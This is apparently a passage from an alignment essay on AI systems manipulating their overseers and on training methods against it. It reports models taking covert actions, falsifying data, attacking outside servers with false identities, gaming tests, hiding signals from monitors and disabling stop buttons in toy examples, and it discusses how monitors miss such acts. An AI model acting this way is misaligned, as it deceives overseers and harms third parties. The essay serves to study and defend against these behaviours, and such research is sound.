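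A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is what one would expect if the models had learned the principle. However, the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make the models more aware of this, and more common when they made the models less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a rule such as "don't act covertly when someone may be checking", which is close to the noticing rule. The experiment can't fully separate the principle from such a rule, because a model that suspects a test no longer believes the case is unchecked.

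By 2026 OpenAI was using written principles throughout its training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released in September, describes teaching Astra the company's Model Spec through many varied worked examples, in the hope that Astra's judgment would extend to new situations. The card compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the highest reasoning setting.

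| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer that has refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for another way in after a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have memorised them. It designed the third after an incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It didn't train Astra on copies of that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The third test is therefore a fairly direct check of whether an aversion learned in one setting carries over to another, and on this evidence it does. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks here doesn't mean that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

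OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of written principles. The comparison also concerns restrictions on what the model may do to computers. The model can infer from a blocked command or a locked server that somebody objects, but it gets no such sign from the overseer reading the Birch report.

### Deception and manipulation in the September 2026 system cards

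OpenAI also tested whether Astra misleads its users. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as reports of work the model hadn't done, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the model needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. Both tests resemble the experiment in which Williams and colleagues hid booking errors from simulated users, and the improvement suggests that developers can considerably reduce this kind of deception through training. In both tests, however, the testers could compare the model's claims with a record of what it had done.

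The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test that involved influence over simulated people. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects. It invented false identities to deceive their developers and made useful contributions to win their trust, so that they would later accept malicious code. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more plainly.

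This is a serious failure to extend an aversion from stated prohibitions to unstated ones, and the ban on manipulation is usually unstated. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Astra also deceived outsiders rather than its overseer, and it might treat the two differently.

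Apollo Research tested Astra for strategic deception over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. When questioned after falsifying labels, it sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction, the behaviour Christiano's questioning test was meant to expose. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

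To test the models in conditions closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI defines serious misbehaviour as conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. This standard is very close to informed approval, since it doesn't require the user to have noticed anything. Astra referred to being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model referred to being tested.

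The monitor based its verdicts on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there and better at controlling what it writes. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better aligned may be a warning sign.

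Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which tests a model in thousands of simulated scenarios, but acknowledges that the company's testing still has limits. The model's *System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of large-scale manipulation. Testers asked a version with reduced safety training to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did this more effectively than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less effectively than Claude Mythos 5.1. The released model handled long conversations about influence operations less safely than Opus 5 had.

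Those results concern people who use the model to manipulate somebody else. The person giving the instructions wants the manipulation, so the results can't show whether the model would manipulate her. They do show that the model would be able to manipulate people if its disposition against doing so failed. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests advanced models, didn't address this question either. It examined how far Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

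### What an audit can count

An audit counts only misbehaviour that the auditors, or the models they use as judges, can recognise. Suppose the auditors have the same blind spots as the overseer in the earlier example, who catches 80 of 100 manipulations. Before training, they record 80 cases. After training, they record none, whether the model has learned the manipulation rule and stopped all 100 or has learned the noticing rule and continues the 20 they can't recognise.

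If auditors find no instance of an act in 20,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 0.015%, but only if they would have recognised the act. More runs don't remove this limitation, because a form of manipulation that the auditors always miss could occur in every run.

A 24-hour audit of Anthropic's earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, done before its internal release, found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the model's most concerning behaviours. This account comes from *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. OpenAI said it "would likely be unable to catch" a model that deliberately underperforms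 in tests, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

Auditors could estimate how much manipulation they miss by planting manipulative reports, much as Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to test tired overseers. But the estimate will probably be too low, because the test can include only manipulations that somebody has thought of, and a capable model may find others.

### A direct test of manipulation

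None of these experiments trained a model to avoid manipulation that its overseer recognises and then measured its influence on her in cases where she recognises no manipulation. Such a test looks feasible for cases like the Birch report. Experimenters could write purchasing tasks in which they know the better supplier, then show some readers the assistant's report and others the same facts in a shuffled order. Suppose 70 of 100 readers choose Birch after reading the assistant's report, but only 40 of 100 choose it after reading the shuffled facts. The 30-point difference would measure the report's influence without depending on any reader having noticed it.

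The overseers would rate only short reports with crude manipulations, and the experimenters would keep the readers' choices out of the training. If the assistant then stopped shifting choices in long reports as well, it would have learned something close to the manipulation rule. If it stopped only in short reports, the noticing rule would describe its behavior better, but the experimenters would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that it had only learned to keep short reports balanced. They would also need to vary which supplier has the easier delivery targets, in case the assistant was innocently following a template.

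The idle factory example doesn't fit this design. Experimenters could measure how far the story moved a reader towards reliability, but they couldn't score the assistant against a hidden truth, because there is no agreed answer about how far the story should have moved her.

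## Ways to train against manipulation without having to notice it

Comparing one of the assistant's reports with a shuffled version of the same facts would take about 200 readers, so developers couldn't do it for every report in training. They need an easier way to stop an agent from learning its overseer's blind spots. They could reduce those blind spots by telling the overseer what the agent knows or by dividing the agent's work into parts she can check. Or they could arrange training so that the agent gains nothing by exploiting them.

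### An overseer who knows what the agent knows

Christiano calls the problem of telling the overseer enough "informed oversight." To reward the right actions, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knows about why an action is good or bad. In the purchasing example, she would have to know why her assistant put Birch first. If she did, her actual approval would match her informed approval, and an agent that learned to predict her approval would avoid the Birch report. But to get this knowledge out of the agent, developers would have to solve much of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

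A person working alone couldn't keep up with a very capable agent. IDA, Christiano's scheme to build approval-directed agents, therefore makes the overseer more capable along with the agent. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with help from many copies of the current agent, each working on part of it. In the distillation step, developers train a new agent to do alone what the whole team could do. Copies of the new agent then join the next team. If each team is more capable than the agent it trains, every agent has an overseer who knows more than it does.

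Alignment researchers have also discussed letting a team inspect the inner workings of later agents. If training changes agents gradually, an agent needs some minimum number of rounds to develop a way of fooling a given team, and the team can use those rounds to look for signs of trouble. With about ten inspections, the team could find the last of 1,000 versions that it can still oversee, by repeatedly halving the range. A sceptic asked what the team would look for and how it could be sure of catching every kind of attack. The proposer replied that this was the hard part and still very open, but hoped that a team could reject any agent it couldn't understand.

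### Wei Dai's dilemma

Dividing a task into small pieces can also protect the overseer from influence, because a short, simple question leaves little room for anything that would manipulate her. In the supplier case, one person could score the two prices and another the two delivery records, and a third could combine the scores using the overseer's stated priorities. If price counts for 60% and delivery for 40%, the result might be

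$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 6 = 7.2 \;\text{ for Alder}, \qquad 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 8 = 6.2 \;\text{ for Birch}.$$

Nobody has read the report from beginning to end, so its order can't have swayed anyone.

Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that this protection has a serious drawback. He compares helping someone with translating a sentence. A good translator can't explain most of what she knows, and she can use that knowledge only when she reads whole sentences in context. If she gets the words one at a time, she will translate them too literally and won't notice that the sentence is ambiguous.

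Dai thinks people's sense of what being helpful means works in the same way. When he tries to act corrigibly, he forms a picture of the user and uses it to work out what the request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. Much of this depends on judgment he can't put into words. A person who sees only small pieces of a task can't apply that judgment, so the agent can't learn it from her. Christiano had already accepted this kind of loss for ordinary skills, describing an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries. Dai thinks such an overseer would probably understand too little about language and helping people.

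Large pieces let the overseer use her judgment but also expose her to influence. An experienced buyer who read the whole Birch report might sense that something was wrong, but the order of the facts could also sway her.

The agent might instead learn about helpfulness from outside sources, such as books, recordings and questions to other people. Dai sees the same dilemma here. If the agent learns from people and the pieces of information are large, it may corrupt them and then learn their corrupted idea of helpfulness, but if the pieces are small, it won't learn everything it needs. He concludes that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least not in any way he can see.

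Another participant suggested that a community of AI researchers could spend a long time preparing the overseer to find ambiguities. Dai doubted that this would preserve what he wanted to keep. He argued that people who couldn't use their natural understanding of others would be acting as "human transistors", following a procedure that developers could just as well write as a program. Christiano saw two advantages in using people anyway. Amplification and distillation could turn a procedure that works but is far too slow into a fast one, and people can contribute more than hand-written code even when they see only small inputs.

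Christiano hoped to resolve the dilemma by finding a "core" of reasoning that wouldn't start to optimise in incorrigible ways as teams of agents made it more capable. The core should also become more competent at tasks such as understanding the user, spotting ambiguities and deciding when to ask a question. He was not optimistic about finding one that was highly competent at these tasks from the start. He called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work, and granted that even a good core wouldn't settle how to stop people's values from drifting.

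This answer is more convincing for the Birch report than for the idle factory. A core can avoid writing the Birch report by refraining from choosing an order because of where it will lead the overseer, which requires little tact. To decide whether to tell the story of the idle factory, the assistant needs the judgment that Dai expects small pieces to lose. Checkers who score suppliers with fixed weights would ignore the story, but they couldn't say whether the overseer ought to change the weights.

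Dai also worried about what the agent would do before it became competent. He expected it either to refuse everything except literal-minded tasks or to make frequent mistakes, such as breaking into a bank when someone asks it for money. Christiano didn't expect it to be substantially more dangerous than a typical human assistant, because the danger depends on many things besides how well an assistant understands the user. They had also been using "corrigible" differently, as Dai acknowledged in a note added to his post. Christiano meant an agent that helps as well as it can, so even a clumsy assistant could qualify. Both wanted experiments on dividing up real tasks.

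### A second rater or a later rating

Developers could also have the agent's work rated by someone who has never spoken with it, an option Kenton and colleagues raised in 2021. Suppose a second purchasing manager sees her colleague's stated priorities, both suppliers' terms and the decision, but not the report. She would probably notice that Birch was the worse choice and give the assistant a low rating, even if neither manager suspected anything about the order.

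This works because she sees different evidence. If she had to read the report to rate it, its order could sway her too. An agent trained on her ratings could also learn what she tends to miss, as the chatbot in the booking experiment did with its judge. In the idle factory case, her advantage would be that the story hasn't changed her priorities. She could report that her colleague now cares more about reliability, but to call that a mistake she would have to rely on her own view of how much reliability matters.

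Another possibility is to change when overseers rate an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy through hindsight feedback, in which overseers see an action's outcome, usually a simulated one, before they rate it. A chatbot that praised a hopeless business plan would lose its good rating once the user saw the business fail.

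Hindsight might make the supplier case worse, because the overseer would learn about the consequences largely from the assistant's monthly reports, which would show Birch meeting nearly every target. To show her what went wrong, a simulation would have to include what she would have paid Alder and how Alder would have performed. Without that comparison, she might think better of the original report after a year than she did at first.

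A later rating also gives the agent a reason to influence what the overseer sees in the meantime. Demski's agents avoid this problem by asking for the overseer's judgment beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think it will be safer to judge the actions of superhuman systems in advance and deal with sycophancy by other means. One of their experiments, on loan applications, shows how feedback based on outcomes can go wrong.

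### Feedback on steps instead of results

Overseers can rate the steps an agent takes instead of the results it achieves. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, explain how this could remove an incentive to manipulate. Suppose an assistant talks to the same users repeatedly and its developers train it to maximise the users' total satisfaction. It could do so by influencing them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, an action doesn't get a higher rating for changing their future preferences, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to change them.

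Uesato and colleagues concede that this "does not directly prevent" an agent from influencing people's preferences. But they think it is better than watching for manipulation and penalising it, because penalties can deal only with what overseers detect. They ask how anyone would determine whether a system was influencing its users' preferences, and point out that decisions that look harmless individually can have large effects together.

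Their experiments don't test this argument. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school math problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having it imitate people's worked solutions. In both cases, a second model helped choose among the answers. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, 16.6% with rewards for final answers and 14.8% with worked solutions. But when the answer was right, the reasoning contained a mistake in 12.4% of cases after training on final answers and only 4.4% after training on worked solutions. For example, one model correctly calculated that a man would use 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the claim that there are two days in a day.

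The human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Counting only the mistakes that both raters found lowers the 12.4% to 2.1% and the 4.4% to 0.6%, while counting those that either rater found raises them to 22.8% and 8.3%. The result also comes from a subject in which bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on results to work less well elsewhere, since manipulation, unlike a mistake in arithmetic, can improve the result that developers measure.

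Feedback on steps requires the overseer to understand the steps. Engineers can score a computer chip by its area and power consumption, but they need detailed expert knowledge to judge each decision in its design. The purchasing overseer could rate the assistant's choice of order as a separate step if the assistant showed her the choice and she knew why order mattered. If the step she rates is "write a comparison of the suppliers", she is rating the whole Birch report again.

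### Approval without reward for later effects

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is Farquhar and colleagues' way of removing an agent's incentive to prepare for later rewards. It trains the agent on the reward for the current action alone, but the overseer includes in that reward her own forecast of how useful the action will be. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is how heavily the agent weighs later rewards, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's forecast, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximise

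$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \quad \text{(ordinary)}, \qquad r_t + r^A_t \quad \text{(MONA)}.$$

The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

In the supplier case, suppose the overseer rates the even-handed report 7 and the Birch report 9 after reading them. She then rates each of twelve monthly reports 6 if she chose Alder and 8 if she chose Birch. With every rating counted equally, the assistant's totals are

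$$7 + 12 \times 6 = 79 \;\text{ for the even-handed report}, \qquad 9 + 12 \times 8 = 105 \;\text{ for the Birch report}.$$

MONA removes the 24 points that Birch would bring through the monthly reports. The assistant then has no reason to want easier delivery targets, its original motive for steering her. But it still gains 2 points if she likes the Birch report more than the other one as she reads it. MONA removes the whole incentive to steer her only if she would rate both reports equally, or if she judges the plan before the report can affect her.

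Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for example by making a rater think that its action will turn out well. They therefore say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. They hope that developers will find one-step manipulation easier to deal with than manipulation spread over many steps, and they advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately.

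They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same feedback. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and the program's score depended on passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests the researchers had withheld. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so it wasn't starting from ordinary behaviour.

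The loan experiment is the closest of the three to the Birch report. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its rewritten version. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone and used that signal to decide. It called a $5,000 loan small compared with a Welsh applicant's income, but described an otherwise identical English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms.

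The monitor rarely found anything to penalise in these summaries. The researchers exposed the trick by changing the nationality on the applications, which greatly reduced the model's score. The same change barely affected the score of a model trained using MONA. That model did about as well as possible without using nationality, even though nobody had taught the monitor to recognise slanted wording. This is good evidence that removing a later payoff can prevent a subtle form of influence that the overseer doesn't notice. However, the model in this experiment was influencing its own later decision, not a person.

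In the third setting, a simple simulated world, an agent pushed blocks into a hole monitored by a camera. It earned 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for each step. The camera ended the task when it detected the first block falling in, so the agent could earn a second point by blocking the camera first. This increased its total reward as long as the whole scheme took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon blocked the camera, but a MONA agent with accurate forecasts from the overseer pushed in one block, as the researchers intended. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but they could still find a horizon that avoided the trick.

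Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and based approval on how good the resulting decision was. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, even though it was still optimising only one step. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan seems good in advance, because an agent rewarded for actual consequences can learn to produce them in ways nobody understands. This is their main evidence against hindsight feedback, although the fixed copy was another model, not a person looking back on a decision.

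Approval given in advance limits what an agent can achieve. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve of it beforehand, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues think the risks from present systems are still limited, so they recommend better monitoring for them instead of MONA. They developed MONA for future systems whose actions people can no longer evaluate reliably.

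### A goal that accepts correction

An agent might also manipulate its overseer to avoid being corrected. For example, it could hide a mistake because she would retrain it if she knew. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to remove that motive from almost any goal, without the loss of performance that usually comes with short-sighted training.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to an agent, and there is an even chance that the overseer will ask it to stop, in which case it gets nothing. The agent can disconnect the stop button, which lowers its payoff by 1. If it has to obey any request it receives, its expected payoff is 5 if it leaves the button connected and 9 if it disconnects it first, so it disconnects it.

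Hudson begins by giving the agent a free way to ignore requests. Doing the task and ignoring any request is now worth 10, so there is no point in paying to disconnect the button. The agent then gets the score it would expect for each action *if* it ignored all requests, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for obeying them. In symbols, where $Q(a,\text{ignore})$ is the expected value of action $a$ under the original goal when the agent ignores requests,

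$$R(a, i) = Q(a, \text{ignore}) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[\,i = \text{obey}\,].$$

| Action | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and obey requests | 5 | $10 + \delta$ |
| Disconnect the button and ignore requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect the button and obey requests | 9 | $9 + \delta$ |

The agent now scores highest by doing the task and obeying requests. It considers only this immediate score, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding correction for its own sake. Under a further assumption about how the agent's goal affects the world, the agent also performs as well as before until it is corrected.

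Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might trigger a shutdown command, either legitimate or illegitimate, and it could press a button to disable either kind. With the transformation, the agent usually disabled only the illegitimate commands, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to behaving as if updates didn't exist while still accepting them. An agent that received a large reward for being updated also did well, but it often passed up ripe fruit next to it to seek an update. Hudson calls these results preliminary, and they provide little evidence yet about language models.

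The transformation deals with only one motive for manipulation. It leaves the agent's original goal in place, so if that goal favours easy delivery targets, the assistant still has a reason to write the Birch report. Hudson relies on the original goal to give the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed. The method also depends on somebody sending a correction, and an overseer who is content with Birch won't send one, even if the assistant would accept it.

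### Influence with nothing to gain

If disconnecting the button in Hudson's example didn't reduce the agent's reward, the two actions in which the agent obeys requests would both give a reward of $10 + \delta$, and the agent would have no reason to leave the button alone. Hudson notes this limit and recommends designing the channels for correction so that disrupting them lowers the agent's reward. In general, removing a reward for influencing people makes an agent indifferent to influencing them, whereas an agent averse to manipulation would choose the less manipulative of two equally rewarding actions.

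An indifferent agent's behaviour may depend on habits it picked up earlier. A model that learned to write from a great deal of advertising might write persuasively whether or not it gained anything from persuading people. The loan experiment offers some evidence that habits can outlast rewards. At one point, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still avoided mentioning it openly and signalled it through tone. The researchers think it did this because it tended not to mention nationality even before training. They also warn that a model with a settled "character" might game its rewards in ways that training didn't directly encourage.

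Small habits can have large effects when many people use the same system. Suppose an assistant always describes the longest-established supplier first because its template does, and being first raises a supplier's chance of winning a contract by 5 percentage points. Over 1,000 contracts, about 50 would go to a different supplier. Developers could prevent this by having the assistant randomise the order, but they would first have to realise that order mattered. They couldn't randomise every choice of word or example in the same way.

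Accidental influence should usually be weaker than deliberate influence. An agent that gains from steering people can search through many ways of ordering and phrasing what it says to find the one that works best, and it will search better as it becomes more capable. Removing the incentive to steer removes the reason to search, so it could prevent the most effective manipulation even if much minor steering remains.

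### Training passivity outside a narrow domain

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, has tried to measure manipulation directly. His formal measure compares the values an overseer would have after the agent acts with those she would have if it did nothing. Harms noted that this would discourage the agent from telling her about the history of philosophy, which might change her mind in ways she would welcome. A critic added that it could also stop the agent from protecting her against manipulation by other people. Harms agreed and called the measure inadequate, though he thought comparing her values over a very short period would help the agent protect her.

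He has more hope for training on examples. He would choose a small set of familiar tasks and try to identify every form that manipulation could take in them, using only conservative and uncontroversial cases. Outside those tasks, he would train the agent to be passive. He expects an early agent to misunderstand a lot, but hopes it will err on the side of caution. Developers could gradually add permitted tasks as they learned more.

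For the purchasing assistant, the permitted task might be comparing two suppliers of the same part. The developers could study how order, emphasis and omission affect buyers, and train the assistant not to exploit each one. They would have months, whereas the overseer has a few minutes with each report, so they should catch much that she would miss. But they still have to recognise each form of manipulation at some point. If they didn't know that an early lead distorts how people read later facts, their training wouldn't cover the trick in the Birch report.

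A passive assistant is much less useful. It could compare Alder with Birch, but it might do nothing if the overseer asked whether to make the part herself, renegotiate an existing contract or redesign the product to avoid needing the part. She would most want a very capable system's help with these questions, because she knows least about them. Passivity can also leave her worse informed. If a salesman from Birch had misled her, an assistant that had learned to stay out of unfamiliar situations might not tell her.

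Telling the story of the idle factory would probably not be a permitted task, since people disagree about whether it is manipulative. The assistant would not tell it, even if it would have taught the overseer something she needed to know. The charity course for Armstrong's billionaire would also not be permitted, at least at first.

Another participant in the discussion with Harms suggested a less restrictive rule that would allow the agent an ordinary amount of influence for each request. If someone asked to learn about philosophy, the agent could influence her views roughly as much as a typical course would, without trying to convert her or to shield her from anything that might change her mind. Harms found this promising but worried about a propagandist who might give resources to agents that instil certain values in their overseers. An agent could stay within a limit on total influence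 and still use all of it to promote the propagandist's chosen values.
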